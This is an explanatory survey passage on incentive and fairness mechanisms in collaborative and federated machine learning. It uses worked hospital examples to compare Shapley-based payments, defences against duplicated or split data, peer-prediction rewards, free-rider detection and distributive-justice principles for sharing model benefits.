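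Alkarmi and colleagues also ran a small test with three contributors, each holding 400 images of handwritten digits. When an image cost 0.001, Shapley payments and externality payments gave similar results. When it cost 0.01, some contributors would have done better working alone than joining under Shapley payments. Shapley payments still produced a slightly more accurate model than externality payments, but a lower total net benefit. The comparison favours externality payments partly because the researchers calculated the efficient outcome directly. They leave a procedure for contributors to reach it to future work. The theory behind externality payments also requires each contributor's data to be useful to at least three members, counting the contributor itself, so it would not cover a pool of two hospitals.

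Sometimes one contributor's data do harm, for example when a hospital follows a different clinical protocol and its records bias the model for other hospitals' patients. Externality payments then charge the hospital for the harm, and if its data do more harm than good overall, it will be better off leaving. Shapley payments don't always have this effect. In one set of simulations, a mildly harmful contributor stayed in the pool under Shapley payments because it was compensated for the harm the others' data did to it.

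### Reaching an equilibrium

An equilibrium analysis finds where contributions could settle, but contributors may not know one another's costs or what the others will do. Some recent work therefore lets them adjust their contributions during training. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026), contributors change how much data they use in each round as they move towards an equilibrium. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (2026) uses a similar process, in which each contributor raises or lowers its contribution, whichever improves its own position.

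One of the mechanisms it studies, which Murhekar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses payments that add up to zero. Any equilibrium in which contributors supply data then maximises a chosen measure of their welfare. That measure can be the average benefit, or give extra weight to the contributors who benefit least. The designers therefore have to decide how much weight to give those contributors before they can say which equilibrium is best.

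Another approach is to stop rewarding contributors with the accuracy of the shared model, because that reward lets them free-ride on other people's data. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) instead rewards them through a scoring function and argues that this makes free-riding impossible. Even so, under some conditions every contributor's best choice is to make no effort.

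*Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) finds a similar limit in a market where contributors collect data to estimate an average. No payment rule can make collecting data a contributor's best choice regardless of what the others do, because if nobody else collects real data, the best response is to collect none either. An equilibrium in which contributors report honestly requires at least two of them to collect data, even if one could collect it all for less. If the two cheapest contributors can collect data at $1 and $3 per point, total welfare falls at least $2 short of the best possible.

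## Copied, split and invented data

So far, contributors have chosen only how much real data to supply. But a hospital might also submit the same archive under two names, divide it among several subsidiaries, or make up records. If the pool pays by measured contribution, each of these tactics can raise the hospital's payment without improving the model.

### Entering the same data twice

Hospital 1's data are worth 7 points alone, hospital 2's are worth 5, and together they are worth 8. Under the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every joining order, hospital 2 gets 3. Suppose it now registers k names and submits the same data under each one. In any order, only the first of its names to join adds anything. That name adds 5 if it joins before hospital 1, and 1 if it joins after. Hospital 1 comes ahead of all k names in one order out of every k + 1, so hospital 2's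 total payment is:

5 × k/(k + 1) + 1 × 1/(k + 1) = 5 − 4/(k + 1)

Hospital 2 earns 3 points if it submits its data under one name, 3.67 if it submits copies under two names and 4.64 under ten. The model is still worth 8 points, so the extra points come from hospital 1. At $10,000 a point, a single copy moves about $6,700 from hospital 1 to hospital 2. With three names, hospital 2 gets $40,000, the same as hospital 1, although hospital 1 has the better data.

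Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, proved that this happens whenever datasets overlap in the way these two do. Adding another copy never lowers the copier's total. The first copy brings the largest gain, and with more copies the total approaches the value of the dataset on its own.

Copying is profitable because a contributor can add up the payments made to several names, but the values of several models do not add up in the same way. Under Sim and colleagues' formula for model rewards, with ρ at 1, hospital 2 would be due two models worth about 3.4 each if it used two names, or one model worth 4.8 if it used a single name.

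### Charging for every name

Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, tested copying on images of handwritten digits. In the first test, ten parties each held 1,000 images of one digit, and one party entered up to 50 copies of itself. Accuracy over all ten digits fell slightly. In the second, an honest party held 0s and 8s, while another party held 2s and 8s and entered up to four copies of itself. With Shapley values based on accuracy, the copier's combined value rose with each copy and the honest party's value fell.

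Their remedy is to make everyone who submits data also buy a model. Each party pays for the improvement over the model it could train alone. The market divides the receipts using Shapley values, but a coalition's value includes each member's improvement as well as the model's quality.

In the hospital example, hospital 1's model improves by 1 point and hospital 2's by 3, so they pay in $10,000 and $30,000. The new Shapley values divide the $40,000 in the ratio 7 to 5. Hospital 2 gets back $16,667, so it pays $13,333 net for a much better model. If it enters a copy of its data under a second name, the two names together pay in $60,000 and get back $32,667, so the copy costs it an extra $14,000.

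Ohrimenko and colleagues proved that copying is never profitable under this rule if each party's data become more useful as others join. The two hospitals' overlapping data become less useful, but the rule still works in that example, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The rule also doesn't have to distinguish a copier from an honest newcomer with the same data, because only the newcomer wants the second model. However, it excludes anyone who has data but no use for a model. A patients' association with a valuable archive would have to buy a model it didn't want before it could be paid.

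Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar had earlier proposed lowering the Shapley value of any dataset that resembled the others. Ohrimenko and colleagues object that this also reduces the pay of contributors who copied nothing.

### Rules that do not reward copies

Han and colleagues looked for ways to divide the value that would remove the incentive to copy. Copiers gain under the Shapley value because extra names shift its weight towards small coalitions, where overlapping data add most. The Banzhaf value and leave-one-out do not have this weakness. Han and colleagues also designed a "Robust Shapley value", which gives less weight to what contributors add to small coalitions. The table applies these rules to the hospital example. Each cell gives hospital 2's total in points, then hospital 1's.

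| Rule | Hospital 2 uses one name | Two names | Three names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3.00 and 5.00 | 3.67 and 4.33 | 4.00 and 4.00 |
| Banzhaf value | 3.00 and 5.00 | 3.00 and 4.00 | 2.25 and 3.50 |
| Banzhaf value, rescaled to total 8 | 3.00 and 5.00 | 3.43 and 4.57 | 3.13 and 4.87 |
| Robust Shapley value | 3.00 and 5.00 | 2.00 and 3.17 | 1.50 and 2.83 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 and 3.00 | 0 and 3.00 | 0 and 3.00 |

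Under the Banzhaf value, hospital 2 gains nothing from one copy and loses from two. But hospital 1 also loses a point when hospital 2 makes a copy, and the payments then total 7 instead of 8. The rule violates efficiency, the axiom that the shares add up to the whole. If the pool rescales the payments to distribute all 8 points, copying becomes profitable again.

The Robust Shapley value keeps symmetry, additivity and the null player axiom, but gives up efficiency. A single copy lowers hospital 1's payment from 5 to 3.17, a larger drop than under the ordinary Shapley value. "Robust" therefore means only that the copier doesn't profit. A hospital willing to lose a point itself could still copy data to hurt a rival.

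Copiers could try to avoid attention by altering each copy slightly. Han and colleagues proved that this earns them little extra if each altered copy adds little to a coalition that already has another version. For example, if each adds at most 0.05 points, two altered copies submitted under two names can together earn at most 0.1 points more than two exact copies would.

### Splitting one dataset among several owners

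A contributor can also earn more by splitting its data among several names, without copying any of it. Suppose hospitals A and B each have 2,000 scans, model quality grows with the square root of the number of scans, and the joint model earns $100,000. Each hospital's Shapley value is $50,000. If B splits its scans between two subsidiaries, with 1,000 each, their Shapley values total about $54,500, and A's falls to about $45,500.

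Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this a shell company attack in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. They proved that splitting a group of records raises its expected total payment when the records come from one population and their benefits diminish in a particular way, as they do with the square root. They propose a faithfulness axiom, which requires that a group's value not depend on how the other records are grouped. The only rule that satisfies both this axiom and their group versions of Shapley's axioms is to calculate a Shapley value for every individual record and pay each contributor the sum over its own records. A and B then get $50,000 each, however many subsidiaries B sets up.

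They tested it on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which they had trained further on 30 logo images from each of four brands. They split Google's images into a group of 20 and a group of 10, and did the same with Sprite's. With ordinary group values, both brands' royalties rose so much that each earned more than Vodafone from pictures generated from prompts for a Vodafone logo. With the faithful values, the shares stayed about the same.

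Grouping can change the results even when nobody cheats. Lee and colleagues divided 442 diabetes patients by sex, age and body mass index in seven ways, and added up the values for each age group. With ordinary group values, each of the three age groups ranked first under at least one division, but the youngest group always ranked first with the faithful values.

This remedy weakens the null player axiom. A hospital whose good and bad scans cancel out may add nothing to any coalition of hospitals, yet it can still earn money because some of its scans are useful individually. The rule also takes more computation, although Lee and colleagues offer a shortcut that makes the computation grow only slightly faster than the number of records. The rule does not stop copying, since a copied record counts as a new record. Lee and colleagues describe protection against both copying and splitting, for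 any measure of model quality, as an open problem.

The pool must also decide what counts as one record. The faithful rule removes the advantage of splitting by paying everyone as if they had already split their data as far as possible. A hospital that can save one scan as 40 separate slices may be able to raise its payment without setting up a subsidiary.

### Why no Shapley rule can stop false names

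Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, proved that a pool cannot both pay every registered name its exact Shapley value and make false names unprofitable. Their proof uses one example, which can be restated with hospitals. One hospital has scans and another has the matching diagnoses. Neither dataset is worth anything alone, and together they are worth 8 points, so each hospital gets 4. The first hospital then splits its scans between two names, and the model needs both halves. All three names are now equally necessary, so each gets 2.67, and the hospital with the scans gets 5.33 in total.

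With k names, the hospital gets 8k/(k + 1) points. At $10,000 a point, the second name adds $13,333, the third $6,667 and the fourth $4,000. If each extra name costs $5,000 to set up, the hospital will stop at three. Registration fees and identity checks can therefore limit splitting, though they also burden honest contributors.

Burnat and Davidson's own remedy changes who or what counts as a contributor. It works as follows:

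1. The pool compares all the submitted records and links those that look like versions of the same thing.
2. It treats each linked cluster as a single contributor, and keeps one representative version of the repeated records.
3. It calculates a Shapley value for each cluster.
4. It divides each cluster's payment among the names that submitted the records in it.

If hospital 2 enters its archive twice, the copies form one cluster, which still earns 3 points. Burnat and Davidson simulated eight providers with 60 examples each and had one of them cheat. The table gives the cheating provider's total payment as a multiple of what it would have earned honestly, averaged over 50 runs.

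| What the cheat does | Ordinary Shapley value | Clusters based on similarity | Clusters based on the true owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies data under several names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Splits its data among three names | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Clustering by similarity removed the profit from copying but not from splitting, because the parts of a split dataset need not resemble each other. To detect a split, the pool's operators have to know who owns each account, which in real pools requires evidence such as linked accounts, licences or proof of identity.

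Whether the method works also depends on how similar two records must be before the pool links them. In one test of splitting, a loose threshold raised the cheat's payment to 1.84 times the honest level, because it merged the records of unrelated providers. The thresholds that worked differed between kinds of data. On a set of photographs, the method fully removed the gain from near-copies when the threshold was 0.90 or higher. On news articles it did so at 0.90 or lower, while at 0.95 the cheat earned 1.78 times its honest pay. Burnat and Davidson propose a way to estimate a safe range before anyone is paid, and it worked on another set of photographs that they had not used to develop it.

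A pool that receives the same data under two names cannot tell from the data whether they belong to one owner or two. Suppose hospital 3 honestly collects data with the same information as hospital 2's. The Shapley value would pay each of them 1.83 points and cut hospital 1's payment to 4.33. If the pool instead groups hospitals 2 and 3 in one cluster and splits the cluster's payment equally, they get 1.5 points each and hospital 1 keeps 5. Hospitals 2 and 3 each lose a third of a point because the pool has to guard against copiers. This is fairly easy to defend on grounds of contribution, since two sources of the same information add no more than one. Someone who bases desert on effort would object that hospital 3 did all the work of collecting its data but gets only half the cluster's payment.

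### When nobody knows the right answers

All these rules need a way to measure how good a model is, usually with test cases whose answers the pool knows. Sometimes nobody has those answers, as when a pool wants to pay hospitals to carefully label thousands of scans whose diagnoses no biopsy has confirmed. If it pays a fixed fee per label, a hospital can label everything "healthy" without looking. Paying hospitals when their labels match has the same weakness, because two hospitals that always answer "healthy" will match every time.

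Peer prediction pays only for agreement beyond what chance would produce. A version for two hospitals works as follows:

1. Both hospitals label many scans, including some of the same ones.
2. The pool picks a scan that both have labelled, and awards $1 if the labels match.
3. It then picks two different scans, one from each hospital, and deducts $1 if those labels match.
4. It repeats this for other shared scans and adds up the results.

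Suppose 30% of the scans show a tumour and each hospital is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Their pairs of labels then occur at these rates:

| Labels | On the same scan | On two different scans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "tumour" | 25.0% | 11.6% | +13.4 |
| Both "healthy" | 57.0% | 43.6% | +13.4 |
| First "tumour", second "healthy" | 9.0% | 22.4% | −13.4 |
| First "healthy", second "tumour" | 9.0% | 22.4% | −13.4 |

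Honest labels match on 82% of shared scans and on about 55% of unrelated ones, so each hospital earns about 27 cents a scan. If both hospitals always answer "healthy", each wins $1 and loses $1 every time, so neither earns anything. A hospital that guesses at random also earns nothing on average, because its labels match equally often whether or not the scans are the same.

Correlated agreement, which Shnayder and colleagues proposed in 2016, extends this idea to labels that correspond but aren't identical. One hospital might write "glioma" where another writes "astrocytoma". The pool uses everyone's reports to estimate a table like the one above, and rewards every pair of labels that occurs together more often than expected by chance.

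However, a hospital can exploit this by swapping "tumour" and "healthy" in all its reports. Its "tumour" reports then coincide with other hospitals' "healthy" reports more often than they would by chance. If the pool estimates the table from those reports, it will reward the mismatched pair, and the hospital will still earn 27 cents a scan for labels that are nearly always wrong.

### Rewarding agreement without the table

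*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) removes this weakness by going back to exact matches. Its rule needs no estimated table, so a pool can work out payments as reports arrive. The rule assumes that hospitals agree on each label more often than chance and confuse any two labels less often than chance. Under this rule, a hospital in the example that swaps its labels loses about 27 cents a scan.

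If every hospital swaps its labels in the same way, their labels still match and they all earn the full reward, so the rule also works only if most hospitals are honest. Suppose 60% of a large pool is honest, 40% swaps labels, and the rule pairs hospitals at random. An honest hospital earns 27 cents a scan in 60% of its pairings and loses as much in the other 40%, for an average gain of about 5 cents a scan. A hospital that swaps labels loses about 5 cents a scan on average. If the proportions were reversed, the honest hospitals would lose money.

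In federated learning, contributors send model updates instead of labels. Witt and colleagues treat each adjustable number in the model as a question with two answers, up or down, and their rule pays contributors when their updates move the number in the same direction. On handwritten digits, the payments were closer on average to exact Shapley values than those of correlated agreement, and took far less time to calculate. In a factory test, five sites trained a model on 672 images to spot missing components on circuit boards. The rule gave a lower reward to the one site with poor data and similar rewards to the other four.

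Witt and colleagues also tested the rule on small add-ons to large language models for general text, finance, medicine and computer code. Honest contributors earned the most, those that did no training earned about zero, and those that reversed their updates received strongly negative rewards.

The rule rewards agreement even when it doesn't reflect contribution. If a hospital uses two names, they agree on every scan, so when the rule pairs them the hospital earns about 45 cents for each name instead of 27. The rule therefore encourages copying unless the pool already knows who owns each name.

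### Invented measurements

Peer comparison can also deter contributors from making up data. In the blood-pressure example, the hospitals measured contributions by information gain, which depended on the number of readings, not their values. A hospital with three patients could invent 12 more readings and raise its measured contribution from 1 bit to 2. Burnat and Davidson cite a related 2025 finding by Zheng and colleagues that contributors can exaggerate the value of their data under the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out.

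The forger does not know the drug's true average effect, so it can only base the invented readings on its three real ones. Suppose the other hospitals have 100 patients in total, and each reading has a noise variance of 100. The expected squared distance between an honest average of 15 patients and the others' average is about 7.7. If the forger centres its 12 invented readings on the average of its three real ones, the expected squared distance is about 34.3. If the pool charges $100 for each unit of squared distance, the honest hospital expects to pay $767 and the forger $3,433. Measuring 12 real patients is therefore cheaper than inventing their readings if each measurement costs less than about $222.

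In 2023, Yiding Chen, Jerry Zhu and Kirthevasan Kandasamy proposed a scheme that needs no money. It gives each contributor a noisy version of the others' data, and adds more noise the further the contributor's own submission lies from theirs. Contributors then do best by collecting enough data and reporting it truthfully, provided the others do too. Their combined errors and costs are at most twice the lowest possible total.

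### Pretending to train

In federated learning, a contributor can also skip the training and send back an update that only looks real. It might send random changes or imitate how the shared model has been changing. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya report that training usually still succeeds when some participants do this, but the model is worse and the honest participants are treated unfairly.

*Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) studied contributors who train honestly at first and then stop. A hospital might do this in a long project if its budget shrinks or its priorities change. An older detector adds up evidence over many rounds, so a contributor's honest start can hide what it does later. When 30% of contributors stopped training after two rounds on a digit-recognition task, many of them escaped detection until the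 end.

Nakamura's detector judges each round separately. Contributors report which parts of the model changed most during their training. The server works out what a contributor would report after imitating past versions of the model, and looks for similar reports. It also looks for reports that differ from everyone else's, which helps it catch other kinds of faking.

Nakamura tested the detector with ten contributors, one of whom stopped training after the second round. The tests covered 40 combinations of four datasets, even and uneven divisions of the data, and five ways of pretending to train. The detector's average F1-score, which reflects both missed cheats and false alarms, was at least 0.90 in 39 of them. In several combinations, the older detector scored zero even when it ignored past rounds.

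A detector with an F1-score of 0.90 can still raise many false alarms. If a project lasts 50 rounds and the detector catches the one pretender in all 48 rounds of pretence, it could wrongly accuse honest contributors about 11 times and still score 0.90. The server leaves accused contributors out of the model for that round, so each false alarm also excludes good data.

The lowest average score, 0.861, came from income data divided unevenly among contributors. Four of the five runs went well. In the fifth, the detector flagged an honest contributor whose pattern happened to look like an imitation. The average and spread of the scores suggest that this run scored only about 0.39.

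### Honest data that look false

The same thing can happen with peer comparison. Suppose a hospital honestly measures 15 patients from an unusual population, in which the drug's true effect differs by 10 points from its effect elsewhere. At $100 per unit of squared distance, the hospital would pay about $10,800 on average, three times what the forger pays. Yet its readings may be the most useful in the pool, because nobody else has data on those patients.

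Peer prediction can pay an expert more for hiding a correct diagnosis than for reporting it. In a set of 100 scans, for example, 30 might show a common tumour that every hospital recognises, 10 might show a rare tumour that only one specialist hospital recognises, and 60 might be healthy. If the specialist labels them all correctly, its labels match another hospital's on 90% of shared scans and 54% of unrelated ones, and it earns the difference, 36 cents a scan. If it labels the rare tumours "healthy", as the other hospitals do, it earns 42 cents. Witt and colleagues' proof does not cover this case because it assumes a hospital can choose only how to report each label it arrives at, whereas the specialist also knows which tumours the others will miss.

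Witt and colleagues argue that uneven data usually weaken the pattern of agreement without reversing it, and their tests with unevenly divided data support this. But a rule that works on average may still underpay a hospital whose data are unlike anyone else's. Unusual data can earn the most under the Shapley value, because they add something new, but the least under a rule that pays for agreement. A pool that combines the two may therefore both pay and fine a hospital for the same rare cases.

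If other hospitals treat similar patients, comparing the hospital only with them would help. Otherwise, the pool can respond to disagreement by checking the data instead of cutting the payment. An independent radiologist could re-read a sample of the scans, or an auditor could compare readings that look invented with the patients' original records.

A pool that audits its contributors must decide how large the fines should be. Hospital 2 gains about $6,700 by entering its data twice. If the pool audits one name in ten and always recognises a copy, the fine has to exceed $60,000, twice what hospital 2 earns honestly, to make copying unprofitable. Suppose the auditors also wrongly condemn one in every 100 honest contributors they examine. The expected loss averages only $60 per honest contributor, but a wrongly condemned hospital loses $60,000 and has done nothing to deserve it. More frequent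 audits would allow smaller fines, of about $6,700 if the pool audited half of all names.

Peers cannot check the specialist's ten unusual diagnoses of rare diseases, which may look like errors when it submits them, but biopsies or later scans will often show whether they were right. A pool could pay part of the reward at once and the rest when those results arrive.

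## Desert against equality, need and total benefit

Audits and delayed payments can help a pool find out what each hospital contributed, but they don't settle whether contribution should decide what each one gets. A hospital network might care more about treating all its patients equally, helping its weakest member or diagnosing as many people correctly as possible. Carey and Wu describe four versions of their three-hospital network, each of which favours a different principle:

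1. Hospital A is rural and sees too few patients to train a good model alone. Hospitals B and C could manage without it, but the network asks them to join for A's sake. This favours Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.
2. Hospital A has less funding and cannot afford good scanners. The network wants patients to get the same quality of care everywhere, which favours equality.
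3. In the version already described, A has the same funding and equipment as B and C but chose to spend less on its images. This favours desert.
4. All three are well funded and careful, but they see different types of tumour. The network wants the highest overall accuracy, which favours utilitarianism, the view that the best distribution is the one with the greatest total benefit.

Desert fits the third case well because Hospital A deserves less whether desert is based on contribution, effort or sacrifice. It supplies worse data, tries less hard and gives up less, although it could do as much as the others. In the first two cases, A also contributes less, but its staff may work harder than anyone else's, perhaps to get usable images from an old scanner. Giving A a worse model would then add to a disadvantage it did not choose. In the fourth case, all the hospitals make a similar effort,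 and the value of their data depends on which tumours happen to occur nearby.

The other cases match their principles less closely. The difference principle would suit the underfunded hospital as well as the rural one, and might suit it better than equality if accuracy could be equalised only by giving B and C a worse model. Maximising total benefit can also be harsh on the smaller group in the fourth case. If 900 patients have one tumour type and 100 have another, raising accuracy by 2 points for the first group helps 18 people, while raising it by 15 points for the second helps only 15.

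### One formula for four principles

Carey and Wu's training method, UDJ-FL, can follow any of the four principles. It minimises a sum with one term for each contributor:

v₁^γ × H₁^p + v₂^γ × H₂^p + …

H is the model's loss on a contributor's data, which is higher when its predictions are worse. The weight v is the contributor's noise score, and the designer picks a principle by setting γ and p:

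| Principle | Term for each contributor | Who gets more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | v × H | Contributors with noisy data |
| Total benefit | H / v | Contributors with clean data |
| Difference principle | v × H^(1 + β), with a large β | Contributors with noisy data and high losses |
| Desert | H^(−b), with a different b for each contributor | Contributors with clean data and low losses |

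Carey and Wu tested the difference principle with a β of 5. At that value, if two hospitals have equal noise but one has twice the loss, its update gets 2⁵, or 32, times as much weight. As β grows, the weight concentrates on whichever hospital is doing worst.

For desert, b is each contributor's 1/v divided by the sum of everyone's 1/v, where v is the noise score. Noise scores of 0.03, 0.06, 0.12, 0.19 and 0.23 give values of b from 0.49 for the cleanest data to 0.06 for the noisiest. Minimising the printed formula would increase the loss, because the formula raises the loss to a negative power. But in the training procedure, the update and the number that scales it are both negative, so the signs cancel and training normally lowers the losses.

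The procedure gives each contributor's update a weight of b / H^(1 + b). If the cleanest and noisiest contributors in this example both have a loss of 0.5, the cleanest gets about ten times as much weight as the noisiest. If its loss then falls to 0.1 while the other's stays at 0.5, it gets more than 100 times as much. The rule therefore concentrates weight on contributors that are already doing well.

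The noise score estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Each contributor trains a model alone, then measures the entropy of that model's predictions on its own training examples. For a choice between two diagnoses, the entropy is 0.69 if the model gives each a probability of 50% and 0.06 if it gives one a probability of 99%. The contributor's score is the average entropy over all the examples.

### What the desert setting produced

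Carey and Wu tested the method with five contributors on two sets of images, one of handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, and one of traffic signs, some obscured by lens glare. The contributors' data ranged from almost entirely clean to almost entirely unclear. They scored desert by the Pearson correlation between the noise in each contributor's data and the final model's accuracy on that data, with −1 the best possible score.

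The table gives the results for the digits as percentages, except in the last column. The total-benefit row uses the version with the highest overall accuracy. The correlation for training alone comes from the contributors' average results.

| Training | Accuracy on clean test images | Contributor with cleanest data | Contributor with noisiest data | Desert correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributor alone | 65.6 to 77.3 | 96.4 | 91.0 | −0.98 |
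| Federated Averaging | 93.8 | 96.0 | 87.3 | −0.90 |
| Equality | 92.4 | 93.7 | 90.1 | −0.61 |
| Total benefit | 94.3 | 96.2 | 82.1 | −0.95 |
| Difference principle | 90.4 | 90.0 | 86.6 | −0.23 |
| Desert | 88.2 | 95.6 | 64.7 | −0.93 |

The desert setting cost the contributor with the noisiest data more than 22 points compared with Federated Averaging, yet the one with the cleanest data did slightly worse too. On the traffic signs, the noisiest contributor fell from 93.6% to 46.3%, while the cleanest rose only from 97.1% to 98.3%. The noisiest contributor could have reached 89.4% by training alone, so it had a strong reason to leave. (Contributors did gain a model that worked better on other people's clean images, which a hospital might value for unfamiliar cases.)

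On the correlation test, the desert setting scored −0.93 and −0.97, much better than the −0.83 and −0.32 of CFFL, the earlier reputation method. But on the digits, the total-benefit setting scored slightly better than the desert setting, and training alone scored better still. Noisy data are harder to classify, so a contributor with noisy data tends to get lower accuracy even without a deliberate reward or penalty, and the test cannot distinguish this effect from a reward.

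The score for the difference principle has a similar problem. It is the noisiest contributor's gain in accuracy over Federated Averaging minus the average gain of the others. On the traffic signs, the difference-principle setting scored highest of all the methods even though the noisiest contributor lost about 6 points, because the others lost about 14 on average. Rawls cared about the absolute position of the least advantaged, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and by that standard the equality setting did better than the difference-principle setting on both sets of images.

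Overall accuracy is also a narrow measure of total benefit here, because all the test images were clean. Carey and Wu assume that most images people submit to the finished model will be clean. That may be false in a hospital network, since a hospital with an old scanner will keep producing unclear images after training ends.

### Is low noise a desert base?

Carey and Wu's framework uses the same score to measure advantage and contribution, so the contributor with the noisiest data is both the least advantaged under the difference principle and the least deserving under desert. An underfunded hospital and a careless one could have identical scores, although the first seems to need help and the second seems to deserve less. Someone has to examine their budgets and conduct before choosing a principle.

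Noise is a property of a hospital's data, but the luck objection applies strongly when a donor or a funding formula, rather than the hospital, determines the quality of its scanners. Carey and Wu say that the source of the noise does not affect the motivation for their method, because noise always lowers data quality. This is a reasonable argument for giving noisy data less influence on the model, but a weak argument that the hospital deserves worse results.

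A contribution theorist could reply that responsibility for the noise is irrelevant, because clean data help more. But low noise is only a rough sign of contribution, since it doesn't show whether the images are new to the pool. A hospital with few scans might also get a good score only because the model memorised them and became very confident about them.

*Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on one measure. The study used approximate Shapley values to measure contributions to three other qualities: how well the model tolerates noisy data, how well it resists inputs designed to fool it, and how evenly it treats demographic groups. Contributions to one quality were largely independent of contributions to the others, and no contributor was best on every quality.

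A network could try to separate choices from circumstances by comparing each hospital with others that have similar equipment. Suppose noise scores average 0.20 at hospitals with old scanners and 0.08 at those with new ones. An underfunded hospital with an old scanner scores 0.18, and a careless one with a new scanner scores 0.14. The careless hospital has the cleaner data, but it does worse than its peers while the underfunded one does better. This comparison suits the view that effort should be rewarded, but a contribution theorist would object that the underfunded hospital's images are still less useful.

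The comparison also resembles philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between ambitions (people's choices and their results) and endowments (matters of luck). Carey and Wu leave luck egalitarianism out of their framework because they see no direct way to separate the two in federated learning. Yet their second and third cases differ in exactly this way. A hospital network can look up who bought which scanners, even if the difference may not be apparent from model updates alone.

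### Equal errors and proportional errors

Carey and Wu's cases extend a pair of examples from Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*. If one hospital has less data because it has fewer resources, equal error rates may be a reasonable goal. If it has less because it made less effort, the network may prefer to reward the other hospital with a lower error rate. Donahue and Kleinberg define both goals mathematically:

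- Egalitarian fairness at level λ means that no contributor's error is more than λ times another's. At a λ of 1, all the errors are equal.
- Proportional fairness at level α compares a smaller contributor with a larger one. The smaller one's error can be at most α times the larger one's, multiplied by the ratio of their dataset sizes. At an α of 1, a contributor with a fifth of the data can have at most five times the error. An α below 1 is more generous to the smaller contributor.

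They study a simple task in which each hospital wants to estimate an average for its own patients, such as their blood pressure. The shared model is the average of the hospitals' estimates, weighted by their numbers of patients. For two hospitals, the expected squared error of one with n patients, when the other has m, is:

error = noise / (n + m) + 2 × difference × m² / (n + m)²

Here "noise" is the variance of a single reading, and "difference" is the variance of the true averages across hospitals. Pooling reduces the error from noise but pulls each hospital's estimate towards the average of the other's patients. In Donahue and Kleinberg's example, the noise is 10, the difference is 1, and the smaller hospital has 6 patients. A hospital with n patients has an error of 10/n if it works alone.

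| Larger hospital's patients | Smaller hospital's error: alone, pooled | Larger hospital's error: alone, pooled | Ratio of pooled errors | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.667, 1.568 | 0.500, 0.491 | 3.19 | 3.33 |
| 30 | 1.667, 1.667 | 0.333, 0.333 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 40 | 1.667, 1.730 | 0.250, 0.251 | 6.88 | 6.67 |

With 20 patients at the larger hospital, both hospitals gain from pooling, and the smaller one does better than proportionality requires. With 30, the errors are exactly proportional, but neither hospital gains. With 40, both would do better alone.

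When every hospital trains alone on this task, errors are inversely proportional to the amount of data. Donahue and Kleinberg prove more generally that if all the contributors are at least as well off sharing one model as training alone, smaller contributors do at least as well as this proportion requires. This also holds when each contributor gets a version of the model weighted to best suit its own patients, whether or not it could do better alone. With two hospitals of unequal size and one shared model, the formula gives errors exactly inversely proportional to data only when neither hospital gains from sharing.

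Both methods also rule out exact equality when dataset sizes differ, because the larger contributor always has the lower error. But if r is the ratio of noise to difference and no contributor has more than c × r data points, no error can be more than 2c + 1 times another. In the first row of the table, r is 10 and the larger hospital has 20 patients, so c is 2 and the larger error can be at most 5 times the smaller. It is actually 3.19 times the smaller.

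Whether these results favour desert depends on what counts as the reward. In the first row, the larger hospital has the lower error, as a desert theorist might want. But pooling lowers the smaller hospital's error by about 0.099 and the larger one's by about 0.009. If the reward is the gain from cooperation, the larger contributor gets about a tenth as much as the smaller one.

### The case for each principle

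The case for equality is strongest when the good being distributed is an accurate diagnosis. In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) consider public agencies that use predictions to allocate scarce help, such as training places for jobseekers. They argue that people may deserve or need different amounts of help, but that nobody deserves a higher chance of having their share misjudged. The argument seems at least as strong for patients, who did not choose how carefully their hospital prepared its data. It counts against rewarding hospitals for their data with more accurate models, but not against rewarding them with money.

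But equal accuracy can be a poor goal when some data are intrinsically harder to classify. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, point out that if all contributors must have the same loss, none can have a lower loss than the lowest achievable on the hardest data. If the lowest achievable losses at three hospitals are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, equality requires a loss of at least 0.40 at all three, which is another form of levelling down.

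Their alternative is to equalise the gap between each contributor's loss and the lowest loss it could achieve with its own data. A gap of 0.03 would give the three hospitals losses of 0.08, 0.13 and 0.43. Their algorithm, EAGLE, penalises differences between the gaps, but beyond a certain point, increasing the penalty worsens overall performance without further helping the contributors with the largest gaps. Equal gaps would also disappoint the network in the second case, because patients at the underfunded hospital would still get the least accurate diagnoses.

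The difference principle avoids levelling down because it selects the scheme under which the worst-off hospital does best. Suppose equal copies attract little data and give all three hospitals 85% accuracy, while a scheme with rewards attracts more and gives them 93%, 91% and 88%. The principle favours the second scheme, since even the hospital at 88% does better than it would under equality. It permits rewards for contribution, but only because they help that hospital. Desert theorists object that the principle ignores why a hospital is badly off, so a careless hospital has as strong a claim to help as an underfunded one.

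A principle of need, which Kuppler and colleagues call sufficiency, requires only that everyone have enough. A diagnostic model might be unsafe for doctors to use below a certain accuracy. Getting every hospital a model above that level seems more urgent than improving one that is already excellent. But the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the principle doesn't determine how to divide anything above it. A related view, prioritarianism, has no threshold and gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

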